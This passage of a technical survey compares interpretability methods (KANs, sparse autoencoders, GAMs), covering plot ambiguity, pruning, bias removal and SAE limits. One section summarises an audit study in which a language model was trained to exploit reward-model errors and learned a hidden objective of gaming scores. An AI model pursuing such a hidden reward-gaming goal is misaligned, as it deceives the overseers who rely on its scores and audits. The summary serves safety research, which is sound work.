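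That reply justifies keeping a record, but it doesn't make the edits correct. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards might not stop users from introducing harmful bias or deliberately manipulating predictions, and they call for research on how to audit edits.

The objection has less force when the records show what caused the fault. The Münster team could see that the hospital had changed its blood-clotting test, so they could remove those curves without relying on a theory of disease. Levelling the age curve depended much more on judgement. For every edit, a hospital could require the editor to log which treatment or recording practice they blame and what data would prove them wrong.

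## Spline-based networks

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network that learns a separate curve for every connection. Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced the current version in *KAN* (2024) and described it as interpretable by design. The graphs of these curves look like those of a GAM, and a KAN with one layer and one output is a GAM. In a deeper KAN, each graph is still exact but no longer shows how an input affects the prediction.

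### How a KAN works

In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight. Each node adds up what it receives and passes the total through a fixed curve. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve, called an edge function, and the nodes only add:

$$h_q = \sum_p \phi_{q,p}(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is the value of node $p$ in one layer, $\phi_{q,p}$ is the edge function on the connection from $p$ to $q$, and $h_q$ is the value of node $q$ in the next layer. The layer after that is computed from the values $h_q$ in the same way. A list of layer sizes gives the shape of a KAN. For example, a [2, 5, 1] network has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which makes 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 edge functions.

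Each edge function is a spline plus a fixed smooth curve. To build the spline, the program divides the input range into intervals, places overlapping bumps along the range and learns the height of each bump. More intervals allow finer detail, and the program can refit a trained spline with more intervals without restarting training.

The name comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. They showed that any continuous function of $n$ variables on a bounded range can be built from addition and functions of one variable, using two layers and $2n+1$ hidden nodes. The curves in the theorem can be so jagged that no program could learn them, and for decades most researchers considered the theorem useless for machine learning. Liu and colleagues allow any number of layers and nodes, expecting that most functions in science can then be built from smooth curves.

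A newly trained KAN usually has too many curves to read. Liu and colleagues therefore penalise the average size of the curves during training, and add a second penalty for spreading that size over many curves. The program then deletes every hidden node whose largest incoming curve or largest outgoing curve is smaller than a threshold. It can also replace a remaining curve with a formula by choosing a function $f$, such as a sine or a logarithm, and fitting $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ so that $c\,f(ax+b)+d$ is close to the curve.

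Their demonstration uses data from the formula $e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}$. Training made four of the five hidden nodes in a [2, 5, 1] network useless, and pruning removed them. The three remaining curves looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. After the user replaced them with those functions and trained further, the program returned the original expression with 3.14 in place of π. Other random seeds can leave more nodes than the formula needs.

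### One hidden node or several

A KAN of shape [p, 1] only sums one curve per input, so it is a GAM with splines. If its output is the log-odds of death, everything said above about shape plots applies to it, including the difficulty splines have in fitting sudden drops in risk.

A KAN with a single hidden node adds one more curve after the sum:

$$f(x) = g\big(\phi_1(x_1) + \dots + \phi_p(x_p)\big)$$

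This is close to a GAM whose link function is learned from the data. If $g$ only rises, the prediction rises wherever an input's curve rises, but the size of the increase depends on the other inputs.

Many of the KANs that are easiest to read transform each input, add the results at a single hidden node and apply a further curve to the sum. Examples include the pruned network for $e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}$ and a network that learned to divide positive numbers using $x/y = e^{\log x - \log y}$. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (2025), a study of numbers from abstract algebra, describes its KANs similarly, but they typically used more than one hidden node, which changes what the plots mean.

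### Multiplying two numbers

Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN to multiply $x$ and $y$. After pruning it had two hidden nodes, and its curves were lines and parabolas. It used the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2}{2}$$

One way to arrange the calculation is to let the first hidden node compute $s = x + y$ and the second compute $t = x^2 + y^2$. The output is then $s^2/2 - t/2$. This requires six edge functions:

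| Connection | Edge function | Shape of the plot |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ to $s$ | $x$ | rising line |
| $y$ to $s$ | $y$ | rising line |
| $x$ to $t$ | $x^2$ | parabola |
| $y$ to $t$ | $y^2$ | parabola |
| $s$ to output | $s^2/2$ | parabola |
| $t$ to output | $-t/2$ | falling line |

These six plots are easy to read and together contain the whole model, but no single plot shows how $x$ affects the output. The next table shows what happens when $x$ increases from 1 to 2.

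| Value of $y$ | Change through $s$ | Change through $t$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +4.5 | −1.5 | +3 |
| 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |

The same step in $x$ can raise, lower or not change the output, depending on $y$. To see this, a reader has to trace $x$ through both hidden nodes and combine the results, although the plots were supposed to make such algebra unnecessary. An EBM would need a pairwise term for this function, but the term's heat map would show directly that the effect of $x$ reverses when $y$ changes sign.

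*KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up to the original paper, acknowledges that the trained multiplication network is "unclear" to someone looking at it. It also reports a different solution, $xy = \big((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big)/4$, in which $x$ enters both hidden nodes linearly, so neither plot of $x$ is a parabola. Both networks multiply, and each set of plots would be exact for its own network.

*KAN 2.0* addresses this by adding nodes that multiply. With one such node, the network learned the product using only straight-line functions, and the diagram shows the multiplication directly. The software can also test whether a trained network treats two groups of inputs additively, by checking whether the slope with respect to one group changes with the other. The test shows which inputs interact, though according to the paper the result can depend on the random seed and the chosen threshold.

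Editing a curve in such a network can have unexpected results. If a reader deletes the parabola from $x$ to $t$ because it looks wrong, the output becomes $\big((x+y)^2 - y^2\big)/2 = xy + x^2/2$. Deleting a graph in a GAM removes that term's contribution, but here it adds an effect of $x$ that the model did not have before.

### Turning the curves upside down

The plots of a deep KAN can also reverse direction without changing the predictions. In the multiplication network, let the first hidden node compute $-x-y$ and the second compute $-x^2-y^2$. The rising lines now fall and the parabolas open downwards. To compensate, the line from the second node to the output must rise instead of fall. The curve from the first node can stay the same, because squaring gives the same result for $s$ and $-s$. The network still returns $xy$.

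In a medical model, this could mislead a doctor. Suppose a hidden node adds rising curves for age and blood urea, and the predicted risk rises with the node's value. An equivalent network has falling curves for age and urea, followed by a falling curve from the node to the risk. A doctor who saw only the second network's age plot would conclude that older patients are safer. Each hidden node can be flipped independently, so a network with 32 of them has more than four billion possible sets of plots for the same predictions.

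The ambiguity between age and birth year in a GAM arose because $z = -x$ for every patient in the records. A sign flip is possible even when inputs don't overlap, and no amount of additional data would rule it out. The size penalty in training is also the same for both versions, because it uses absolute values.

Centring fixes the heights of the curves in a GAM. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) proves that in a KAN, centring prevents the curves from being shifted but not from being rescaled. A program can shrink every curve that enters a hidden node and rescale the next curve's input to compensate, leaving the network's output unchanged. Flipping the signs of the curves is rescaling by −1.

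Rescaling also affects pruning. If the curves entering an important node were a thousand times smaller, and the next curve were stretched to compensate, the original pruning rule could delete the node as negligible. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that a curve's size can misrepresent its importance, since later layers may suppress it. The paper proposes a score that works backwards from the output and compares each curve's variation with that of the node it enters. Rescaling a node's incoming curves together does not change this comparison.

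Nodes with only one incoming curve are even less constrained. For positive $x$, a network can compute $x^2$ by passing $x$ through a straight line and then a parabola, or through a logarithm and then an exponential. The plot for $x$ can therefore be almost any rising or falling curve. Aggressive pruning makes single-input nodes more likely.

Software could remove some of this ambiguity with a sign convention. If the curve after a hidden node only rises or only falls, the program can flip the node's sign so that the curve rises. A rising input curve then means a higher prediction along that path. This doesn't work for a parabola, which rises on one side and falls on the other, so the plot for $x$ can't be read by itself with either sign.

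### Which conditions survive depth

A second layer weakens all three conditions for a plot to be faithful to the model.

| Condition | KAN with one layer | KAN with two or more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has a fixed meaning that the reader knows | yes, if the columns of data do | only for the first layer, since hidden nodes have no labels |
| The plotted terms sum exactly to the output | yes | only for the last layer, since earlier curves sum to hidden nodes |
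| The reader can see and understand every term | if there are few inputs | if there are few curves, and the reader can also follow every path |

The plots are still faithful in the narrower sense that each shows exactly what its connection computes. A patient person could reproduce any prediction by reading values from the graphs. An ordinary network offers less, since its hidden nodes are also unlabelled and its connections have no curves to inspect. But a doctor who wants to know how age affects the risk can't find the answer in any single plot.

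### KANs for medical, credit and other tables

Several papers present KANs as readable models for the kind of data that GAMs handle. *KACDP* (2024) predicts credit defaults and calls its model "highly interpretable" in the title. *CoxKAN* (2024) makes a similar claim for survival analysis, which estimates how long patients will live. *TabKAN* (2025) reads each input's learned curve as its contribution to the prediction, while acknowledging that deeper layers combine the curves. This reading is correct for one layer, but with two, the sign flip alone makes it unreliable. A lender that used it to choose reasons for refusal could tell an applicant the opposite of what the model computed.

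*A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2024) describes KANs as harder to interpret than decision trees or linear regression, particularly in health care and finance, and suggests adding tools such as SHAP. Doing so would give up the main advantage of a directly readable model. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) combines KAN components with boosting to model interactions among three or more inputs, which are hard to show on a flat graph.

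Other researchers try to make the networks smaller. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, attach a learned switch to every edge function and add a training penalty for each switch that stays on. They also learn the number of layers during training. They tested combinations of these methods on artificial formulas, simulated physical and ecological systems, and two real datasets.

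On 1,030 concrete samples, a standard KAN used 351 edge functions to predict strength, with a typical error of 4.91 megapascals. A version with switches, a choice of depth and extra connections between layers used 64 and had an error of 4.87. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports a similar reduction on concrete data, from 448 possible edge functions to a median of 61 active ones. A person could look through about sixty plots in an afternoon, but a GAM for the same 13 inputs would have 13 curves, and a reader would not have to trace any of them through a hidden node.

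On all ten benchmark formulas, networks with switches but no depth selection were less accurate than the standard KAN. Combining switches with depth selection gave the best results, but even then, accuracy on the simulated ecosystem fell when the network shrank.

Bagrow and Bongard also show that good predictions do not guarantee recognisable curves. They trained a standard KAN on $\sin(x+y^2)$, with more layers than the formula needs. It fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled a line, a parabola or a sine. Adding switches produced the line and the parabola but spread the sine over two layers. The network found the right number of curves only when it could also reduce its depth. With a hospital's data, nobody would know the true formula, so they could not tell from the fit alone whether the network's curves matched it.

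### Recovered formulas

The case for KANs is strongest in science, where researchers often expect a short formula and can check a candidate by other means. Liu and colleagues tested KANs on knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by numbers that stay the same however it is deformed, such as its signature. In 2021 a team that included DeepMind had used an ordinary network to find which other numbers predict the signature, and mathematicians then worked out a formula.

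A KAN with 17 inputs, one hidden node and 14 outputs, one for each possible signature, reached an accuracy of 81.6% with about 200 parameters. The earlier network had reached 78.0% with about 300,000. Another group soon got 80% from an ordinary network with only 60 parameters, which made the KAN's small size less impressive. The KAN's plots made it easy to see which inputs mattered, and with one hidden node they were nearly as simple to read as a GAM's.

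Turning the curves into a formula was harder. In the table, $\lambda$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ are geometric measurements of the knot, and the second formula's numerator is scaled to match the first.

| Formula for the signature | Found by | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda\mu_r/(\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2)$ | mathematicians | 83.1% |
| $\lambda\mu_r/(1.27\mu_r^2+0.74\mu_i^2+0.65\mu_i)$ | a KAN, after the researchers assumed a fraction | 82.8% |
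| A long expression with sines, tangents and nested exponentials | a KAN, automatically | 84.0% |

The automatic formula was the most accurate but hardly easier to understand than a network. A human had to guess the general form of the readable one. Liu and colleagues also searched for other relations among the knot measurements and write that "we have not discovered anything new yet". They found three relations, all of which mathematicians already knew, including one that was true by definition.

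A physics example went better. For one model of how electrons become trapped in a material, the true boundary between trapped and free states is $\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2 = 0$. Here $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ describe the material and $E$ is the electron's energy. A KAN limited to lines and parabolas returned an equation that, divided by its coefficient for $\alpha E$, reads

$$\alpha E + 2.14\lambda - 2.59 + 0.17\alpha^2 + 0.07E^2 + 0.04\alpha + 0.03E = 0$$

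Dropping the small terms leaves $\alpha E + 2.1\lambda - 2.6 = 0$, which is close enough to the correct formula that a physicist could reasonably work it out.

These results support using KANs to suggest hypotheses. They are less informative about hospital records, where there may be no short formula to find and the faults in the data are often irregular. Replacing a curve with a short formula would erase a dip in risk at a treatment threshold, or a spike where someone filled in missing values with the average.

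### All the curves in a small language model

Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, examined what KANs learn from text. They took a six-layer language model of about 10 million parameters and used KAN layers to replace each layer's feed-forward block, a small network that transforms the numbers representing one piece of text at a time. They trained the model on 57,000 short exchanges written in the persona of a fish. Each replacement block had 384 × 384 edge functions, for a total of 884,736 in the model.

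A program reconstructed every curve at 200 points and measured how far it departed from the best-fitting straight line. The researchers counted a curve as nonlinear if the departure was more than a tenth of the curve's overall size, and 87.8% were nonlinear by this measure. Only 0.4% were practically inactive. The figures were almost the same for a model trained on BabyLM, a more varied collection of about 10 million words.

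They also checked whether simple formulas could describe the curves. For the 50 most active curves in each layer, the program tried six kinds of function, including lines, parabolas and cubics. In the first analysis, 93% had a very close match, usually a cubic. In an untrained network the share was about 63%, so training had made these curves smoother. But the check covered only 300 of the 884,736 curves, and the result depended heavily on how much detail the splines could represent:

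| Intervals per spline | Loss on held-out text (lower is better) | Active curves with a close formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1% |

A spline with two intervals can do little more than bend gently. Alves and Vicente conclude that the simple curves come from coarse splines, not from KANs in general. They regard the first three losses as comparable, but the third is 29% higher than the first, so poorer training may explain part of the decline at ten intervals. The drop from 97% to 19% is more convincing because the loss rose by only 8%.

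The curves were useful for pruning. Deleting the least active fifth barely affected the model, whereas deleting curves at random did far more damage. This kind of pruning did not require a KAN, since an ordinary feed-forward block tolerated about as much pruning of its least active nodes.

Alves and Vicente trained several kinds of feed-forward block on BabyLM, with up to ten random seeds each. One test measured how often the model chose the grammatical sentence from a pair. Two ordinary blocks and two KAN variants all scored between 62.4% and 63.1%. The best KAN variant led slightly on this test but trailed on a supplementary one. In a larger experiment with 286 million parameters, that variant predicted text worse than an ordinary block after the same amount of training.

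The KAN whose curves the researchers had examined, which was open to complete inspection, was not among those four. It scored about 59% on a shorter version of the grammar test, compared with about 63% for the leading group, and took roughly twice as long as an ordinary block to generate text. The two variants that kept up are closer to ordinary networks and do not learn a separate curve for every connection. One keeps the ordinary weights and changes only the curves applied between them, and the other shares its curves among groups of connections.

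Alves and Vicente claim little more than this evidence supports. They recommend KANs as experimental tools for studying what feed-forward blocks learn, but not yet as replacements. They warn that a close fit to a formula does not establish a law, and that identifying which curves cause a behaviour would require separate experiments. At one minute per plot, viewing every curve in this very small model would take a person more than 14,700 hours.

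### KANs and AI safety

Liu and colleagues present KANs as a contribution to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Most work in the field examines networks after training, but KANs belong to a smaller effort to build networks that are easier to understand from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, includes them for this reason. It calls them an ambitious route to networks whose parameters correspond to meaningful functions, but notes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated them at the scale of large language models.

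The hope is that an inspector could find dangerous behaviour by reading the network's parts. The multiplication example gives a reason for doubt unrelated to scale. Its six curves are simple and exact, yet *KAN 2.0* describes what they compute together as far from obvious. In a language model, the inputs to each curve are also unlabelled numbers, so a reader would not know what the horizontal axis represents either.

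Evidence about human readers would help settle how serious this is. Liu and colleagues use a hypothetical user, "Alice", to illustrate how people can work with a KAN. Alves and Vicente measured the curves with a program and did not ask anyone to find a fault in them.

A planted-fault test could reuse the census data in which Kaur and colleagues replaced the ages of some high earners with the average, 38. One group would see plots from an EBM, and another would see plots from a two-layer KAN with similar accuracy. A spline grid with five intervals between ages 18 and 90 would be too coarse to show a spike at a single age, since each interval would span about 14 years. A much finer grid could show the spike, but the network could split it among several hidden nodes and invert it in some of them.

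## Sparse autoencoders

A KAN is built with readable curves, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to make the internal states of an already trained network readable. In a language model, such a state is an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents one piece of text at one layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a much longer learned list.

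Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can name. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic found in a language model. By manipulating it, they could make a chatbot bring up the bridge in every response. Finding a direction for something harmful would be more useful, because a developer could then remove it, much as an analyst deletes a faulty curve from a GAM.

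### Rewriting an activation as a sum

An SAE first computes a set of strengths $z$ from the activation $x$, then uses them to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x-b)+c\big), \qquad x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

Here $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns negative values into zero. Each unit $i$ is a latent, which many papers call a "feature". Its strength $z_i$ changes with the text, while its direction $d_i$, a list of numbers as long as the activation, stays fixed. The remainder $e$ is the part of the activation that the sum misses.

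*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as essential that an SAE has far more latents than the activation has numbers. Many different sums can then rebuild the same activation, and training chooses between them by minimising

$$\|e\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared size of the error. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero.

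Suppose the activation is (3, 4), $b$ is zero, and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation equals the sum of the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or the third direction alone with strength 5. The penalty is lower for the third direction because the total strength is 5 instead of 7. The penalty also reduces that strength. With $\lambda = 1$, the best value is 4.5 instead of 5, which leaves an error of (0.3, 0.4).

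SAE software often fixes the length of each direction, because otherwise making every direction longer and every strength smaller would lower the penalty without changing the sum. Fixing the length also prevents the rescaling that makes KAN plots ambiguous. Strengths cannot be negative, so sign flips are not a problem either.

The equations do not name the latents. Peng and colleagues describe the usual way to name them. A language model compares texts that activate a latent strongly with texts that do not, and generates a name for what the first group has in common. A language model then marks which texts in a new set contain that concept, and the researchers check how well the marks agree with how strongly the latent activates. For example, one latent was active on English, French and Spanish passages about the Byzantine Empire. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points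 out that such scores reflect both the quality of the suggested name and whether the latent has a clear meaning, without separating the two.

### Where the likeness to a GAM ends

An SAE is also additive, but it has trouble with each of the three conditions for an exact match: inputs with known meanings, an exact sum, and terms a reader can understand.

A sparse autoencoder's terms add up to an internal state, not to the model's output. Later layers transform that state nonlinearly, so one latent's effect on the output can depend on the others, just as the effect of $x$ depended on $y$ in the multiplication KAN. To find out what a latent does, researchers have to change its strength and see how the output changes.

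The sum also leaves an error, which can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one at a single layer, the language model usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to convert prediction quality into computing power accurately. SAEs have improved since then, but none removes the error, and a harmful pattern inside it would not show up in any latent.

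The label on a GAM's age curve comes from the hospital's records. A label can mislead, as it did for the heart rates of zero, but someone can look up how the hospital coded the data. The name of a latent is a guess based on examples, with no documentation to check it against.

An SAE can have more than 100,000 latents, far too many to read. But only a small fraction are active on any one piece of text, so a reader can look at just those, much as Caruana and colleagues looked at the largest terms for a single patient. This helps explain a particular answer but gives no overview of the model.

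Each latent adds its strength times a fixed direction to the sum. Plotted against strength, this contribution is a straight line, so there is no curve to inspect. A reader looking for faults has to study which texts activate the latent.

### Variants

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, describe the main alternatives to the basic design:

| Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Gated | One part selects the active latents and another sets their strengths, so the penalty no longer shrinks them |
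| TopK | Keeps only the $K$ strongest latents for each activation |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch, so some activations can use more than others |
| JumpReLU | Gives each latent its own threshold and sets any strength below it to zero |
| P-anneal | Gradually changes the penalty from one on total strength towards one on the number of active latents |
| Matryoshka | Trains a series of nested lists of latents, so that the shorter lists also work by themselves |
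| AdaptiveK | Uses more latents for more complex texts |

GPT-4.1-mini scored the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a linear model to predict the score from the activation. In one comparison, the SAE used between 103 and 394 latents, depending on the score. Across ten language models, it reconstructed activations more accurately than SAEs that used a fixed number of latents.

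Most of these changes are meant to reduce error while keeping the number of active latents the same. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working out how well such measures indicate whether people can understand the latents.

### Learned curves and additive predictors

Little work combines KANs with SAEs, although the combination is an obvious idea because KANs learn curves and SAEs learn directions. No SAE for language models that uses KAN layers or splines seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Autoencoders* (2024) and *Kolmogorov Arnold Network Autoencoder in Medicine* (2025) build autoencoders from KAN layers, but do not use them to decompose language-model activations. *SplInterp* (2025) uses the mathematics of splines to describe ordinary SAEs.

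The closest design comes from *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the fixed curve $\sigma$ with a learned ratio of two polynomials. All latents share this curve, so it adds only 20 numbers to the SAE: ten coefficients in the numerator, eight in the denominator and two that set the scale. Further training from an existing SAE takes 4 to 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card. On three language models, the new versions had smaller errors with the same average number of active latents.

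The learned curve would be easy to plot, but it would only show how the SAE converts one internal number into a strength, not what any latent represents.

Additive predictors built on latents are more common. The latents take the place of a GAM's inputs:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Such a model might estimate the probability $p$ that a tweet is happy. Its terms sum exactly to its own log-odds, which satisfies one of the three conditions. If most of the weights $w_i$ are zero, the model can be small enough to read, although the names of its inputs are still guesses.

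Most examples with published results are linear models, so their shape functions are straight lines. An EBM fitted to latents would learn a curve for each latent, but this is not an established method.

Peng and colleagues describe a way to make the latents' names more trustworthy. Once a latent has suggested a concept, a language model can mark every text for that concept, and an analyst can use these marks instead of the latent's activation strengths. A GAM fitted to the marks would have inputs with stated meanings, although some marks could still be wrong.

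### Removing a gender cue

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) contains an early test of whether people can use latents to find and remove a harmful pattern. A classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by recognising gender.

The researchers trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model and found 67 latents that affected its decisions when switched off. They read examples for each latent and switched off those that seemed to be about gender rather than the job. They call this method SHIFT. It requires no extra labelled data and, in principle, no advance knowledge of the fault.

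The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

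Because the groups are equal in size, the first two columns also give the accuracy for people who fit the stereotype and for those who do not. The original classifier was right about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. After the edit, the figures were 92.5% and 84.5%.

The researchers could tell that the edit worked because they had a balanced test set. If their test data had been like their training data, they would have seen accuracy fall from 99% to 92.5% and might have rejected the edit. A correct change to the asthma curve has the same problem when the test patients all received the usual care, and few hospitals have a test set comparable to the balanced one.

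Later papers made the method more accurate or faster. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used an SAE trained for rare concepts and raised profession accuracy by another 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) got similar results to SHIFT on three language models, with fewer latents and much less computing time.

These are good results, but the fault was easy to find. The researchers had chosen gender themselves, and it predicted the training labels perfectly, so it was bound to be prominent among the latents that mattered. The experiment mainly shows that latents can be used to repair a known fault.

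### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A year later, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test with investigators who did not know the fault, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The researchers first taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores.

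Four teams investigated the model without being told any of this. Three discovered the hidden objective by using SAEs, trying to provoke revealing answers, and searching the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or the training data, did not find it.

This is similar to the planted-fault tests in which data scientists read GAM plots. The success rate was much higher than in those tests, where readers noticed 25% of the problems, but the two rates are not comparable. The auditors were specialists working in teams, and they knew that something might be wrong. They also examined only one model, so the test did not measure how often such teams would raise a false alarm about a harmless one.

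The audit also cannot show how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well. That data contained documents describing the errors that the model had learned to exploit. An experiment that gave some teams the data without SAEs and others SAEs without the data would give a better estimate of the SAEs' contribution.

### A fault nobody had planted

Latents have also exposed a fault that was not created for an experiment. Many companies train chatbots on records of which of two answers people preferred. Movva and colleagues trained SAEs on such answers and looked for latents that predicted people's choices. According to Peng and colleagues, people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A chatbot trained on these choices could learn to give toxic answers.

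This case resembles the drop in the PF ratio curve, where a pattern in the graph led researchers to a problem in the data. The evidence here is stronger in that, once a latent has pointed to toxicity, anyone can label the answers and count how often the toxic ones won without relying on the SAE. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) also found that relabelling the harmful examples in one dataset made a model trained on it considerably safer without reducing its general performance. None of the medical studies of GAM plots measured the benefit of such a correction.

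### Weak results on known concepts

SAEs have done worse on tasks where researchers already know what they are looking for. Peng and colleagues summarise two large comparisons from 2025.

In one of them, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Some classifiers used the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 directly, and others used the latents of an SAE trained on those activations. The latents gave no advantage, even when the researchers made the tasks harder with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

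In the other comparison, Wu and colleagues generated texts for 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE. The researchers also tried to make a model bring up a given concept by strengthening the matching latent, but asking for the concept in the prompt and further training on suitable answers both worked better.

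Peng and colleagues argue that latents were bound to be worse for detection because the rebuilt activation contains less information than the original. This explains only part of the result, because a simple classifier can sometimes do better with less information if that information is in a more convenient form, which SAEs were supposed to provide.

The results on steering are less settled. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a reply to Wu and colleagues; according to the reply's title, SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all. Peng and colleagues cite other work in which steering depended heavily on choosing the right latent.

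### Random networks and different training runs

It is also uncertain how much latents reveal about what a network has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The names given to these latents scored about as well as the names given to latents from trained models.

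One likely reason is that even a random network turns different words into different activations. An SAE can therefore find a direction for a particular word, and the name "the word *bridge*" will score well. A good name score shows that a latent follows some pattern in the text, but not that the network uses the pattern. Experiments that switch latents off, as SHIFT does, are better evidence of use because they measure an effect on the model's decisions.

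Training the same SAE twice can also give different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting point. When they trained an SAE with about 131,000 latents on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared in both versions. TopK SAEs varied more than those with the basic penalty.

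When many sums rebuild the activations almost equally well, small chance differences in training determine which one an SAE learns, much as they do for additive models with overlapping inputs. An auditor might find a latent for a dangerous behaviour in one SAE and nothing similar in another. Looking at several SAEs would help, as it does with GAMs, but it multiplies the amount of reading.

### Latents with gaps

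A latent can also fail to activate on texts that fit its name. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues call one cause of this "absorption". They found latents that seemed to detect words starting with a certain letter but missed some of those words. One for S, for instance, was not active on "short".

The penalty on total strength makes such gaps more likely. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for the word "short". Suppose the activation for "short" is $s + t$.

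| Latents used for "short" | Strengths | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One latent with the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The latent for S is then still active on other words starting with S, but not on "short". A reader who looks at its strongest examples sees only words that fit the name, and has no reason to suspect an exception.

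Absorption can make repairs incomplete. If someone switches off the latent for S, the activation for "short" still contains $s$, because another latent has absorbed it. Similarly, if a latent for midwives absorbed the direction for women, switching off a latent called "female" would leave gender in the activations for midwives. Deleting a GAM's asthma curve is also an incomplete repair if the inhaler curve carries part of the effect, but a reader can at least find the inhaler curve by going through a short list of inputs.

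Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption. Their shorter lists have too few latents for every word to have its own, so they have to represent the general pattern by itself.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these mixed results, arguing that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on concepts people already have in mind but are especially good for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, someone can detect toxic answers by writing a prompt or training a classifier, but finding out what makes people prefer one answer over another requires a list of candidate concepts, which an SAE can supply.

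Their examples include a study in which Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and turned the latents' names into hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than simpler methods did, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

In another example, Anthropic researchers gave a language model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Using a method closely related to SAEs, they found a latent for "rabbit" that was already active before the model began the second line, so the model seemed to be planning the rhyme. They confirmed this with further experiments that changed the model's internal state.

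The argument also explains why an unreliable latent can still be useful. Every text that the latent misses is an error in detection, but in discovery researchers only need the latent to suggest an idea, which they can test by other means.

Such tests catch false leads, but they cannot reveal patterns for which the SAE has no latent. This is a serious limitation for safety, where the aim is to find every dangerous pattern. A hospital that used latents to look for faults would know which suspicions it had confirmed, but not how many faults it had missed. Neither the successful examples nor the published cases of faulty GAM curves include a count of everything there was to find.

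Movva, the position paper's second author, also led two of the studies it presents as successes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider tasks with known concepts more important. One example is monitoring a deployed model for deception, where SAEs have to compete with simpler classifiers.

### SAEs in late 2026

The largest laboratories no longer treat SAEs as the main way to understand a network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised SAE research in 2025 after the weak results on detection and steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) described a wider move from reverse-engineering whole networks towards methods that solve specific safety problems.

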